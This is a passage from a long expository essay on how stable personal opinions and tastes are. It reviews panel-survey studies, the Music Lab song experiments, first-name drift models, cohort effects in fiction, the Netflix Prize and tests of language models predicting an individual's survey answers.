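In a typical case, stable differences might account for 60% of the variance, lasting change for 6% and the rest for 34%. Then ω is 6/(60 + 6), or 0.09, which is close to the actual average. No item exceeded 0.26. ω tended to be highest for life satisfaction, personal finances and confidence in particular leaders or parties, and was among the lowest for gender roles, religious identity and civil liberties.

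The measure also distinguishes between items that the earlier method put in the same category. Confidence in the press and confidence in religious leaders had both shown updating, but ω was 0.16 for the press and only 0.05 for religious leaders. People without a college degree changed more than graduates on over 80% of the General Social Survey items. Edelmann and colleagues suggest that college may make people's views more stable, though they warn that graduates differ from non-graduates in many other ways.

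These results support a modest version of the settled model. They don't show that childhood decides everything, because "stable differences" include the effects of whatever happened before the first interview, which for a woman who joins a panel at 55 means more than thirty years of adult life. The method also treats change as a straight line, so if someone becomes devout for a decade and then loses her faith, that change is mostly counted as leftover variance.

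### Do life events change people's minds?

Adults' views could be stable because people form them early and keep them. Or people's surroundings could keep their views stable, in which case a new job or a divorce should change those views.

*Life-Course Transitions and Political Orientations* (Keskintürk, 2024) tested this with four panel surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. It covered six events: marriage, a first child, the end of a marriage, a first job, unemployment and retirement. It compared the change in people who went through an event with the change over the same years in similar people who did not. If support for public childcare rises by 0.03 among new parents and by 0.02 among similar people without children, the estimated effect of having a child is 0.01.

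That was the median size of the effects across 40 political measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 240 estimates, 43 were statistically significant, compared with about 12 expected by chance, but even these had a median of only 0.03. The main exception was starting work, which shifted some attitudes to immigration by 0.08 to 0.10, usually in a conservative direction, and reduced trust in other people. Most of the larger shifts were among people with little or moderate interest in politics.

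This is fairly strong evidence against marriage or parenthood generally pushing people to the left or right, but weaker evidence about any one person. A third of the individual trajectories moved by more than a quarter of the scale, although some of that movement must be noise. If a first child made half of parents more conservative and the other half more liberal by the same amount, the average effect would be zero. Keskintürk found that the effects differed little between people with more and less interest in politics, or between those who went through an event early and late, but they could still depend on other differences between parents.

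More recent work has turned to who changes and when. *Adult belief change* (2025), the introduction to a special issue of the journal *Political Psychology*, concludes that robust evidence shows beliefs changing well into adulthood and that attitudes are less settled than researchers had thought. Edelmann and colleagues could accept the first conclusion and keep their own, because changes can be common but small.

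In the 2025 working paper *Generational Imprinting*, Keskintürk examines white Americans' attitudes to the police after the murder of George Floyd. Keskintürk proposes that a dramatic event changes people of different ages by different amounts, that political leaders then shift their supporters' attitudes in different directions, and that age affects whether the change lasts. *Incremental Predictive Gain from Change*, a conference paper from August 2026, proposes judging the importance of personal change by how much it improves predictions.

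### A changing country of stable people

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. *Cohorts and Cultural Change* (Vaisey 2023) attributed about 85% of this change to cohort replacement. The exact figure depends on how one separates the effects of age, period and cohort, but the finding shows how a country can abandon an opinion without most of its people changing their minds.

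Rare changes of mind can still shift a population's opinion if most of them go the same way. If 1.6% of adults made a lasting change every two years, as the abortion answers suggest, and all of them moved in one direction, opinion would shift by 16 points in twenty years. On most questions, though, people move in both directions and their changes largely cancel out. A population forecast therefore needs to predict how many more people will move one way than the other, which may depend on arguments, leaders or events.

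These results are mostly good news for anyone trying to measure one person's values. If her baseline is stable, her answers from different years all measure the same thing, so we can average them. With a reliability of 0.6, averaging three answers cuts the error from 0.63 standard deviations to about 0.37. The two-year gaps also help, because she has probably forgotten her previous answers. If she were constantly updating her values, her old answers would go out of date and averaging them could make the estimate worse.

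For the same reason, the average of her earlier answers can predict her next one better than her latest answer does. Kiley and Vaisey found this among people over 30 for how liberal or conservative they call themselves. Asking several related questions also helps. Combining the abortion items into a scale made people's scores more consistent without making their views look any more or less settled.

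But a woman's baseline can predict only her next answer to the same question, not her answer to one she hasn't been asked. It also doesn't show whether she supports legal abortion because nearly everyone in her town does or because of something that happened to her sister. Her baseline could be the same in both cases, though her view comes from her group in the first and is closer to an idiosyncratic value in the second. None of Edelmann and colleagues' 609 items measured artistic tastes such as Nora's love of Brahms, though the researchers had no reason to expect different results for such tastes.

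## Songs, first names and novels: how shared taste changes

Forecasts of public opinion can rely on arguments about harm and fairness, which push many people's moral opinions in the same direction. Arguments seem to have less effect on taste, and hardly anyone gives up Debussy because of one. If a population's taste changes for less systematic reasons, it might be no easier to specify than Nora's.

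The answer depends on what a forecaster is trying to predict. It could be a distribution, such as the share of all downloads that goes to the ten biggest hits. It could be a direction, such as whether novelists use plainer words each decade. Or it could be a particular outcome, such as which song will reach number one. A forecaster can be right about one of these and know nothing about the others, just as someone can know a region's climate without knowing what the weather will be on a given day.

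### One market, eight histories

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) released the same 48 songs to several separate groups, which is close to releasing a hit song a second time to see whether it would be a hit again. They built a website, the Music Lab, and recruited 14,341 people, mostly American teenagers and young adults. The bands were so obscure that neither a student radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of them.

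Visitors picked a song from a menu, gave it one to five stars while it played, and could then download it. About a fifth of them, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The website randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

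In the first experiment, the researchers showed 7,149 people the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, they showed 7,192 people the songs in a single column, and in the eight worlds the most downloaded song was at the top. Each world had about 700 members and each independent group about 1,400.

Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is the average difference in market share between two songs, divided by twice the average share. It is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if one song gets every download. Four songs with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% have a Gini coefficient of 0.25.

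Seeing the download counts made success more unequal in all sixteen worlds. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report a typical inequality coefficient of about 0.34 in the first experiment and 0.50 in the second, compared with 0.24 and 0.19 in the independent groups. Every world in the second experiment was more unequal than any world in the first.

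To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged it over all 28 pairs of worlds, and averaged the results over the 48 songs. If there were only three worlds, a song with 10% of downloads in one, 4% in another and 1% in the third would score 6 percentage points, the average of the differences 6, 3 and 9. Two groups with the same tastes will differ a little by chance, so the researchers also split the independent group in half at random, 1,000 times, and compared the halves.

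In both experiments, the worlds differed from each other more than these halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Quality, measured by a song's popularity in the independent group, still mattered. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

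### Why knowing everyone's taste would not pick the winner

Suppose 100 listeners choose between two songs, and we know that 60 prefer song A and 40 prefer song B. If they choose alone, A wins by 60 to 40 every time. Now suppose they can see the download counts, and each of them plays only the song that is ahead and likes it enough to download it. The first listener has no counts to see, so she picks her favourite, and the other 99 follow her. If she is one of the 40, B wins by 100 to 0. Even though we know everyone's tastes, we can say only that A has a 60% chance of winning, because the result depends on who arrives first.

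The real visitors followed the counts far less closely, but the counts did affect what they played. In the first experiment, they had about a 20% chance of playing the song that was currently top and a 7% chance of playing one of average popularity. When the songs were listed in order of popularity, the chance was almost 50% for the top song and about 5% for one of average popularity.

Salganik and Watts also calculated how much a forecaster would gain from knowing the independent group's tastes. They added up the gaps between the predicted and actual market shares of all 48 songs. Guessing that every song would get an equal share gave a total error of 0.77 in the second experiment. Using the independent group's shares reduced the error by only 16%, to 0.65.

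Someone who also knew the order in which people would arrive and how each would react to the counts could in principle work out the winner, but no record company knows this before a song comes out. For a particular outcome like this, one person may well be easier to predict than a population. In Leder's experiment, a woman's ratings of abstract paintings predicted fairly well how she would rate them a week later, while the tastes of 1,400 similar listeners only weakly predicted the chart in any one world. The comparison favours the women, though, because they only had to repeat judgements they had already made.

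It also isn't clear that the counts changed anybody's taste. In the second experiment, people who saw the counts downloaded 40% of the songs they played, and people who didn't downloaded 38%, so the counts may mainly have changed which songs people played. Downloads were also weak evidence of taste, because the median visitor played one song and downloaded none.

### Older listeners, and a longer view

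Teenagers may be unusually easy to influence, so Salganik and Watts repeated the second experiment with 2,930 people who were older, more often male and more international, using only two worlds and an independent group. They liked the songs less and played twice as many of them, but the counts again made success more unequal and less predictable. Inequality was about as high as before, while unpredictability was somewhat lower, perhaps because people who play more songs are less likely to miss a good one. Knowing the independent group's tastes now reduced the forecasting error by 38%.

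The distribution carried over to a new audience, but the winners changed and the ranking was mostly different. "Life's Mystery", an acoustic ballad, had finished in the bottom half in six of the eight worlds of the second experiment, but it came fifth and sixth in the two new ones. A chart from one audience was almost useless for predicting the other audience's chart, reducing the error by 2% in one direction and increasing it by 3% in the other.

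Averaging did make the ranking stable when the audiences were similar. The songs' average ranks over eight worlds correlated at 0.93 between the first two experiments. But a real song has only one history, so its makers can't benefit from that average.

Researchers disagree about whether good songs would eventually have become the most popular. Salganik and Watts thought a longer experiment would have given much the same results, because inequality and unpredictability had levelled off. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* that a later reanalysis by van de Rijt found that popularity moved closer to the independent group's tastes as downloads accumulated. Both could be right if the correction was slow. Real markets also have advertising, critics and radio, so Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to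 be much stronger there.

Hashemi and colleagues repeated the design with 168,480 language-model agents, which chose among 48 new songs by title and read the lyrics of four before deciding which to recommend. On average, seeing the counts shifted the agents' choices away from their independent choices about nine times as far as it had shifted people's when the songs were in random order, and four times as far when they were in order of popularity. These ratios are rough because people heard music and the agents only read words, but they suggest that a crowd of simulated listeners could be a poor guide to how a chart develops, even if each gives a plausible opinion when asked alone.

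### When the makers see the counts too

The songs in the Music Lab stayed the same, but in real life artists also notice what is popular. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 1,008 people make black-and-white pictures of 16 × 16 pixels. Each person looked at up to 12 recent pictures, chose one, changed 1 to 24 of its pixels, and added the result to the collection. In half of the 128 collections, people could see how often others had chosen each picture.

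The Gini coefficient was 0.69 in those collections and 0.61 in the rest. The pictures were also less varied, and people made smaller changes to them, more often extending an existing pattern than turning it into something new. For most of the experiment, outside raters found these pictures less beautiful and less creative. The gap closed or reversed towards the end, though the reversal was not statistically significant. Cautious editing may have helped these pictures catch up, because it is less likely to spoil a picture that is already good.

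Recommendation systems create a similar loop, since they learn from past choices and then influence new ones. They can broaden each person's taste while narrowing the group's taste as a whole. For example, four readers might each have a different favourite author and read two books by that author. Recommendations then lead three of them to swap one book for one by the fourth reader's favourite, and lead the fourth to swap one for a book by one of the other authors. Each person now reads two authors instead of one, but one author accounts for half of the books read, and the Gini coefficient across authors has risen from 0 to 0.31.

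*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports this pattern for nearly all the recommenders it tested, with collective diversity falling by up to 28%. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports that the effect depends on the market. With Amazon data, one system raised the collective Gini coefficient from 0.71 when nobody used its recommendations to 0.95 when everyone followed them. With data from the music service Last.fm, the changes were mostly small. Results from simulated shoppers are weaker evidence than an experiment with people, but they count against the simple claim that recommenders make everyone's taste in music the same.

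### Names that nobody needs to prefer

In *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, Hahn and Bentley (2003) tried to explain the popularity of American first names with a model in which no name is better than any other, even though parents can spend months choosing a name. In each time step, every new baby gets the name of a randomly chosen baby from the previous step or, with a small probability μ, a name that nobody has used.

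Take a village with ten births a year and μ = 0.1. In the first year there are four Marys, three Annas, two Ruths and one Ida. The chance that the next baby is a Mary is 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. It is 0.27 for Anna, 0.18 for Ruth, 0.09 for Ida and 0.10 for a new name. The next two years might go like this:

| Year | Mary | Anna | Ruth | Ida | New names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | none |
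| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Zelda (1) |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | Thea (1) |

The name Ruth became more common by luck in the second year, which raised its chance of being given to each baby in the third year from 0.18 to 0.27. It then gained by luck again. Ida and Zelda have died out. A name with one bearer has a 39% chance of vanishing within a year (0.91¹⁰), compared with about 1% for a name with four. If we ran the village again from the first year, Anna might become the most common name, even with everyone's taste the same.

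After many steps, the model produces a few very common names and many rare ones. Real names follow the same pattern. Hahn and Bentley studied the 1,000 most common names for each sex in each decade of the twentieth century, and found that the number of names at a given level of popularity fell steeply and regularly as popularity rose. For boys, names became about 50 times scarcer with each tenfold increase in popularity. The pattern lasted all century, even though the popular names changed. Mildred was the ninth most common girls' name in the 1900s but had dropped off the list by the 1990s. The most common girls' name by then was Ashley, which had not been on the list before the 1950s.

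The model can also predict differences between distributions. Bentley, Hahn and Shennan (2004), in *Random drift and culture change*, worked out that more invention should make the distribution steeper. The 1990 census sample had 4,275 different names for women and 1,219 for men, so they predicted that the exponent describing the steepness would be 0.13 higher for girls. The actual difference was 0.14. They found similar patterns in the decorations on Neolithic German pots, and a looser fit in patent citations.

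This is a good prediction from very little information, but it concerns only the distribution. Bentley and colleagues point out that nobody can predict which new names will become common. The model also leaves out the reasons parents would give, such as a grandmother called Ruth. It could describe the population correctly without specifying what anybody likes about a name.

### The same distribution from different causes

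But parents might not copy at random, even if the distribution of names looks as though they do. *Random drift and culture change* itself warns that biologists often can't tell random copying from some kinds of natural selection. *Random copying in space* (2011) notes that the evidence for the baby-name model consists mostly of distributions that match its predictions.

In two hypothetical countries, the top four names always have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of births. In one, the names change places by chance. In the other, parents tire of common names, so the top name reliably falls and a rarer one replaces it. The percentages would be the same in both countries every year, so a researcher could only tell the countries apart by following each name over time.

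*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (2021) followed American names in this way and clearly rejected random copying. Rare names tended to gain popularity and common names tended to lose it, by more than chance would explain. *Inferring processes of cultural transmission* (O'Dwyer and Kandler, 2017) used a complete set of Australian names instead of only the popular ones. It showed that popular names alone can give misleading evidence about how people copy, which is a problem for Hahn and Bentley's lists of the top 1,000 names. A model with a bias against new names reproduced the full Australian distribution.

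Americans favour rare names and Australians avoid new ones, which is consistent because a name can be rare without being new. In both countries, the chance model is at best an approximation for names. If people tend to favour rare names, a very common name will probably decline, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting which of thousands of rare names will replace it.

### Novelists and their year of birth

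Fiction shows the direction of change better, because books record how writing has changed over more than a century. Underwood, Kiley and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Succession Explains Most Change in Literary Culture*, studied 10,830 works published between 1880 and 1999. They asked whether fiction changes because writers of all ages respond to the same events and fashions, or because new writers replace old ones (cohort replacement). If writers of all ages respond alike, a 30-year-old and a 60-year-old who publish in the same year should have changed together. Under cohort replacement, the older writer should still write more like other people her own age.

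To measure style, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and estimates how much of each book belongs to each group. It found 200 of these groups, called topics. Some are subjects, such as horses and carriages, but one consists of contractions such as "don't" and "I'm", and another is typical of crime fiction from the late twentieth century. The topics also contain some information about a book's form, since a second program using only the topics could tell collections of short stories from novels about 80% of the time.

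Underwood and colleagues then used 5,572 books by American authors to compare how well an author's year of birth and a book's year of publication explained the prominence of each topic. Publication year mattered far more for words about the Second World War and cars, where birth year accounted for only 5% and 12% of the variance that time could explain. For horses and carriages, birth year accounted for 94%, presumably because writers who grew up with horses went on writing about them. Birth year's average share across topics was 54.7%, with more weight given to large topics and those that changed most over time.

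Birth year, age and date are as hard to separate here as in the surveys. The researchers grouped the years into blocks and also tried other methods. Leaving out age raised the figure to 56.5%, and testing the predictions on books not used to fit the model lowered it to 49.3%. "About half" is therefore a safer description than the "most" in the title.

Writers were less settled than the Americans who answered the General Social Survey. When the researchers compared three works by the same author, a model with lasting changes fitted better for 128 of the 200 topics, and a model with a fixed personal baseline fitted better for 57. But authors changed much more slowly as they got older, so what they learned early still had a large influence.

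The 54.7% is a share of a fairly small amount. For nearly three-quarters of the topics, the time variables together explained less than 5% of the differences between individual books. Even for late-Victorian abstract diction, one of the topics most closely tied to its period, they explained only about 20%. Underwood and colleagues note that they could have explained much more of the variation in a topic's yearly average. Dates are therefore a much better guide to how fiction as a whole was changing than to what any one novelist would write.

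Style is also only indirect evidence of taste. Writers have to sell their books, so a change in style may reflect what publishers or readers want. A novelist may write thrillers but prefer to read poetry. Novels mention cars because cars are common, whether or not the author likes them. The books come largely from library collections, which reflect what librarians thought worth keeping.

A later study, *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, used a different method on more than 23,000 books in English and also found that turnover among authors mattered more than changes within their careers. It divided the change in each topic into the effects of new authors arriving, old authors leaving, and authors changing their subjects. Arrivals had almost twice the effect of departures, which the researchers attributed to the unequal lengths of authors' careers.

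That makes changes in fiction harder to forecast than generational change in opinion surveys. If writers change slowly after their first books, today's young novelists offer some clue to what fiction will be like once older novelists have stopped writing. But a forecast for thirty years ahead depends heavily on people who have not yet published anything, some of whom are now young children.

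## Film ratings and the attempt to compute one viewer's taste

Leder's volunteers rated the same paintings more than once. Predicting how someone will rate something for the first time is harder than predicting how she will rate it again. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, opened a public contest to predict first-time ratings of films.

Netflix recommended films with a program called Cinematch, which predicted how many stars a customer would give each film. According to Sill's *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, the company's founder, Reed Hastings, spent the Christmas holiday of 2005 trying to improve the program with spreadsheets, but soon found the problem too hard for him. In October 2006, Netflix offered a million dollars to whoever could reduce Cinematch's error by 10%.

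*Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) reports that Netflix gave contestants 100,480,507 ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 anonymous customers, on a scale of one to five stars. The ratings covered only 1.2% of the possible pairs of customer and film. Netflix held back another 2.8 million ratings, from the last few films each customer had rated, for contestants to predict.

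The score was the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, so a two-star error counts four times as much as a one-star error. Cinematch scored 0.9525 on the half of the hidden ratings that decided the prize, which made the target 0.8572.

More than 50,000 people took part over nearly three years. On 26 July 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reduced the error to 0.8567 stars, an improvement of 10.06%, or just under a tenth of a star. A rival team submitted an equally good entry twenty minutes later and lost because it was second.

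### Two short lists of numbers

The most successful single method was matrix factorisation, which three members of the winning team explained in an article they wrote while the contest was still running. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, start with the same parts as Anna's and Ben's ratings of the harbour and the portrait:

predicted rating = overall mean + film effect + viewer effect + match between viewer and film

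In their example, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 stars above the average film, and Joe, a critical viewer, rates films 0.3 stars lower than the average viewer does. Without the formula's last term, the prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

The last term is the person-by-object interaction. Psychologists calculate it after people have rated the pictures, but a recommender needs it beforehand. Matrix factorisation therefore gives each film a short list of numbers for its traits, and each viewer a list of the same length for how much she likes those traits. Multiplying the two lists trait by trait and adding up the products gives the match. With two traits and invented numbers, Joe's match with *Titanic* might look like this:

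| Trait | Joe | *Titanic* | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirky (+) or mainstream (−) | +0.6 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Serious (+) or escapist (−) | −0.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 |

The match is −0.8, so the prediction falls from 3.9 to 3.1.

The program learns these numbers from the ratings. It starts with arbitrary values, goes through the known ratings one at a time, and shifts the numbers a little to reduce each error. If Joe gave *Titanic* 4 stars, the prediction was 0.9 too low. With a step size of 0.1, his number for quirky films changes by 0.1 × 0.9 × (−1.0), from 0.6 to 0.51. Adjusting the other three numbers the same way raises the prediction to about 3.25.

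A further rule pulls every number towards zero, so that a few odd ratings don't have too much influence. The winning team used a similar rule for some of its estimates of the viewer effect, dividing the sum of a viewer's deviations by the number of her ratings plus 10. A newcomer who rates two films 1.5 stars above expectation gets a viewer effect of 3/12, or 0.25, so the program treats her almost as an average viewer. After 90 such ratings, her effect would be 1.35.

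The traits come without labels, but people who know the films can often tell what they represent. In the Netflix data, the first trait ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to more serious films with strong female leads, and the second from quirky independent films to formulaic mainstream ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* had similar scores on both traits but differed on a third.

### Tastes that nobody else shares

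The program can describe a viewer only in terms of traits it has learned from the ratings of many people. Suppose Nora gives an extra star to any film with Brahms on the soundtrack, and no other customer cares. Knowing which films have Brahms would help to predict her ratings, but the program would have to work that out from the ratings. Since only Nora's ratings depend on Brahms, the only evidence that a film contains any is her own rating of that film, which is what the program has to predict. If a few hundred other customers shared her preference, the program could identify the films from their ratings.

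This limit doesn't apply to rare combinations of common tastes. Koren and colleagues mention lists of 20 to 100 traits. Even if a viewer can only be above or below average on each trait, 20 traits allow about a million combinations, more than twice the number of customers in the data. Such a list could describe the only customer who loves both slow Westerns and films about nuns, as long as other people love one or the other. A customer's whole set of ratings can also be distinctive. Netflix cancelled a second contest after researchers argued that some of the anonymous customers might be identifiable from the data.

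Nora's problem would disappear if the program had a description of each film. Koren and colleagues cite a project that does this for music, the Music Genome Project, whose trained analysts score songs on hundreds of characteristics for the internet radio service Pandora. If the program had a list of the composers on every soundtrack, a handful of Nora's ratings might be enough to reveal that she likes Brahms.

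The rules allowed contestants to use outside information about the films, but Feuerverger and colleagues report that none of the top teams did, apparently because it didn't improve their scores. They suggest that with so many ratings, the data already contained most of this information indirectly. That is plausible for tastes that many people share. The contest was a poor test of whether it holds for less common tastes, because even perfect predictions for Nora would hardly change an average over 1.4 million ratings.

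### The trouble with Napoleon Dynamite

After the contest, Netflix released the hidden ratings and the winners' predictions. Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, calculated the winners' error for each film. Among films with more than 50,000 ratings, the error was largest for *Napoleon Dynamite*, a cult comedy from 2004, at 1.1934. That is worse than the error of 1.1296 across all films from guessing the overall mean rating every time.

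This is a different problem from Nora's. *Napoleon Dynamite* had 116,362 ratings, with many from people who loved it and many from people who hated it, but their ratings of other films did not predict well which group they would be in. A common taste can be as hard to predict as a rare one if it has little connection to the program's other data.

Slee concluded that the contest had dealt with quirky users, at least well enough for someone to win the prize, but not with quirky films. The users' quirks, however, were mostly rating habits, such as giving higher marks after a run of good films. These habits affect how people use the star ratings more than what they like.

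### How much of the success was personal

Such habits greatly affect the score. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes a model that leaves out the match between viewer and film. It allows for films going in and out of fashion and for viewers becoming more or less generous. It also allows for daily variation, since the ratings a viewer gives on one day tend to cluster around a single value, which might reflect her mood or someone else in the household using the account.

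When the model also included how many films a customer had rated that day, its error was 0.9278, clearly lower than Cinematch's. But Koren points out that it can't produce personal recommendations, because it contains no information about which films suit which viewers.

We can estimate how much of the variance in ratings each method explained by comparing its squared error with the squared error of always predicting the overall mean.

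| Prediction | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mean | 1.1296 | 0% |
| Film's average rating | 1.0528 | 13% |
| Film effect and viewer effect | 0.9841 | 24% |
| Cinematch | 0.9525 | 29% |
| Koren's model without matches | 0.9278 | 33% |
| Winning entry | 0.8567 | 42% |

These errors come from three different sets of ratings, but Netflix built the sets to be alike. What people in general think of a film explains 13% of the variance in ratings, and the winning entry explains about three times as much. Most of that gain comes from viewers' generosity, moods and other rating habits. Matching viewers with films adds only about 10 percentage points.

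Personal taste may contribute closer to 14 points. The number of films rated in a day helped Koren's model much less once the model also included matches, so that number probably partly reflected taste. Even so, private taste accounted for about a third of the variance in Hönekopp's ratings of faces. If films are similar to faces in this respect, the winners captured less than half of private taste.

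### When viewers disagree with themselves

Some of the winners' error was unpredictable, because people don't rate films consistently. In an experiment described in *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017), people rated the same film trailers several times. Only 35% gave consistent ratings, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

*Recommending And Evaluating Choices In A Virtual Community Of Use* (Hill, Stead and colleagues, 1995) had already used such inconsistency to estimate a noise ceiling. The researchers ran an early recommender by email, in which 291 people rated films from 1 to 10. Six weeks after people joined, the researchers asked 100 of them to rate the same list again. Twenty-two replied, but three had evidently copied their old ratings. For the other 19, the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.83.

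The highest correlation a prediction could be expected to reach with a person's ratings is the square root of 0.83, or 0.91. This is higher than 0.83 because both sets of ratings contain noise, while a perfect prediction of what somebody really thinks of a film would contain none. Hill and colleagues predicted each person's ratings from those of people with similar tastes, and these predictions correlated with the actual ratings at 0.62. The verdicts of two nationally known critics correlated with them at only 0.22.

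The recommender's correlation of 0.62 means it explained 38% of the variance in ratings, out of a possible 83%. Fourteen years later, the winning Netflix entry explained 42%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.65. This small gain may understate the progress, because Hill's volunteers had rated an average of 183 films each, while Netflix had deliberately included many customers who had rated few. The ceiling of 0.91 may also be too high, since the 19 people who rated the whole list twice were probably more careful than most, and some may have remembered their first answers.

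The same correction applies to the Netflix score. When viewers have re-rated films on a five-star scale, the root mean square difference between their two ratings has ranged from about 0.56 to 0.82. This difference includes the noise in both ratings. If each rating has noise with a standard deviation of σ, the difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, while the best possible prediction has an error of σ. Dividing by √2 puts the limit between 0.39 and 0.58, well below the winning error of 0.86. On these figures, noise made up between a fifth and just under half of the winners' squared error. Without the correction, the higher figure of 0.82 would wrongly suggest that the winners had almost reached the limit.

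The Netflix data were probably noisier than the data from any experiment. Families shared accounts, and customers often rated films long after watching them. Netflix had also altered some ratings and dates to protect customers' privacy.

Feuerverger and colleagues thought the 10% improvement was close to the best anyone could do with this data. They may be right, since so many teams tried. But while the average film had 5,654 ratings, the average viewer had given only 209, and many viewers had rated fewer than five films. More ratings from the same people might have revealed tastes that no method could find in this data, so 10% may not be the limit of what can be learned about a person's taste.

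### Prediction without reasons

The lists of numbers contain little information about why people have the tastes they do. Joe's +0.6 for quirky films summarises his past ratings and helps to predict the next one. The program would make the same prediction whether he got this taste from an older brother who ran a film club or from being bored by everything else on television.

The Netflix data also contained an unexplained change in the population. The average rating rose noticeably from about the start of 2004. Feuerverger and colleagues list several possible causes, including a change in what the stars meant, a new recommender or a different mix of customers, but say nobody knows which is right.

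A correct prediction also doesn't show that the viewer endorses the taste it describes. One of Hill's users complained that the recommendations were mostly tense dramas, when that person watched other things too. People who give star ratings are at least making a judgement. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), two Netflix executives explain that the company tested changes to its recommendations mainly by measuring whether members kept their subscriptions and how much they used the service. A series that keeps a viewer up until two in the morning does well on those measures, even if she wishes she had gone to bed.

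### Recommendations since the contest

Netflix never used the winning entry. Boykis quotes an explanation that the benefit would not have justified the engineering work, and that the business had moved on to other kinds of personalisation.

The basic idea has lasted longer, and *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, a recent working paper by Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, still describes differences in viewers' tastes with a small number of dimensions. Its model also accounts for what people have watched before and for the effect of the recommendation itself, since people may watch a film partly because it was at the top of the screen. Five of the six researchers were at Netflix, so they could check the model against a randomised experiment there.

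gentic.news' *Netflix Study Quantifies the True Value of Personalized Recommendations* reports model-based estimates that replacing Netflix's current system with matrix factorisation would reduce viewers' engagement by 4%, and that showing everyone the same popular titles would reduce it by 12%. The method from the contest would therefore keep about two-thirds of the current system's advantage over a list based on average taste.

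These percentages do not measure accuracy. A viewer who gets a poor recommendation can search for something else or settle for her second choice, and the time she spends watching may hardly change. A fall of 12% is therefore compatible with large differences in taste.

The gains were largest for moderately popular titles, as Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* also reports. This makes sense if most people would find the hits without help, while a title that very few people like gives the system little evidence about who else might like it.

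## Language models asked to predict one person's values

A large language model might detect a taste that only Nora had, which the programs in the Netflix contest could not have done. It learns which words are likely to come next by training on enormous amounts of text, including film reviews, concert programmes and biographies of composers. If Nora writes that she loves Brahms's Clarinet Quintet, the model can suggest a film with his music on the soundtrack, even if nobody else has ever liked the film for that reason.

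Most tests of this ability have used opinions instead of tastes, because large surveys already hold hundreds of answers from the same person.

### Two hundred statements from one person

Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, built a test called IndieValueCatalog from the World Values Survey. They used data from 93,279 people, who had answered an average of 242 of the 253 questions, and rewrote every possible answer as a statement, such as "I feel very secure these days". The fine version has a separate statement for each answer option, while the coarse version merges answers that point the same way, such as "very secure" and "quite secure".

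The researchers set aside 800 people. They gave a language model up to 200 of one person's statements, then asked it to pick her answers to 39 other questions. These were the percentages of correct answers:

| Prediction | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o, told nothing about the person | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o, told only demographic facts | 60.3 | 40.7 |
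| GPT-4o, given 200 statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| Most common answer in the survey | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| Majority answer of the most similar respondents | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Small model trained on the survey | 74.7 | 60.6 |

Ten leading models of 2024, given 200 statements of what a person thought, scored between 55% and 65% on the coarse version. These scores were better than random choice, but giving all 800 people the survey's most common answer to each question worked slightly better than any of the models, and it required no information about the individual. The comparison is a little unfair because the models did not have other respondents' answers to the same questions.

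Jiang and colleagues concluded that demographic facts cannot stand in for a person's own statements. GPT-4o's scores only weakly support this. It scored 60.3% when given facts such as age and income, and 60.6% when given 50 of the person's statements. On the fine version, it scored higher with the demographic facts than with 200 statements. Adding demographic facts to the statements barely helped, but that could also mean that GPT-4o made poor use of both.

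### What training added

The better evidence comes from models that the researchers trained themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on the answers of other respondents, using up to 1,600 people for each question. This raised its score on the coarse version from 54.3% to 74.7%.

In a separate comparison, a version that learned only from demographic facts reached 67.4%, and one that learned from statements reached 73.5%. Choosing the most common answer scores 65.0%, so demographic facts added 2.4 points, less than a third of the 8.5 points that statements added.

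A much simpler method scored 73.7%, nearly as high as the best trained model. It searched the whole survey for the people who shared the most statements with the person and copied their majority answer, which is the idea behind Hill's 1995 email recommender. The trained model needed less data, since the simple method fell to 70.4% when it could search only 1,600 people. But the closeness of the two scores suggests that training mostly taught the model which opinions go together. Both methods would probably miss a value that nobody similar to the person shares.

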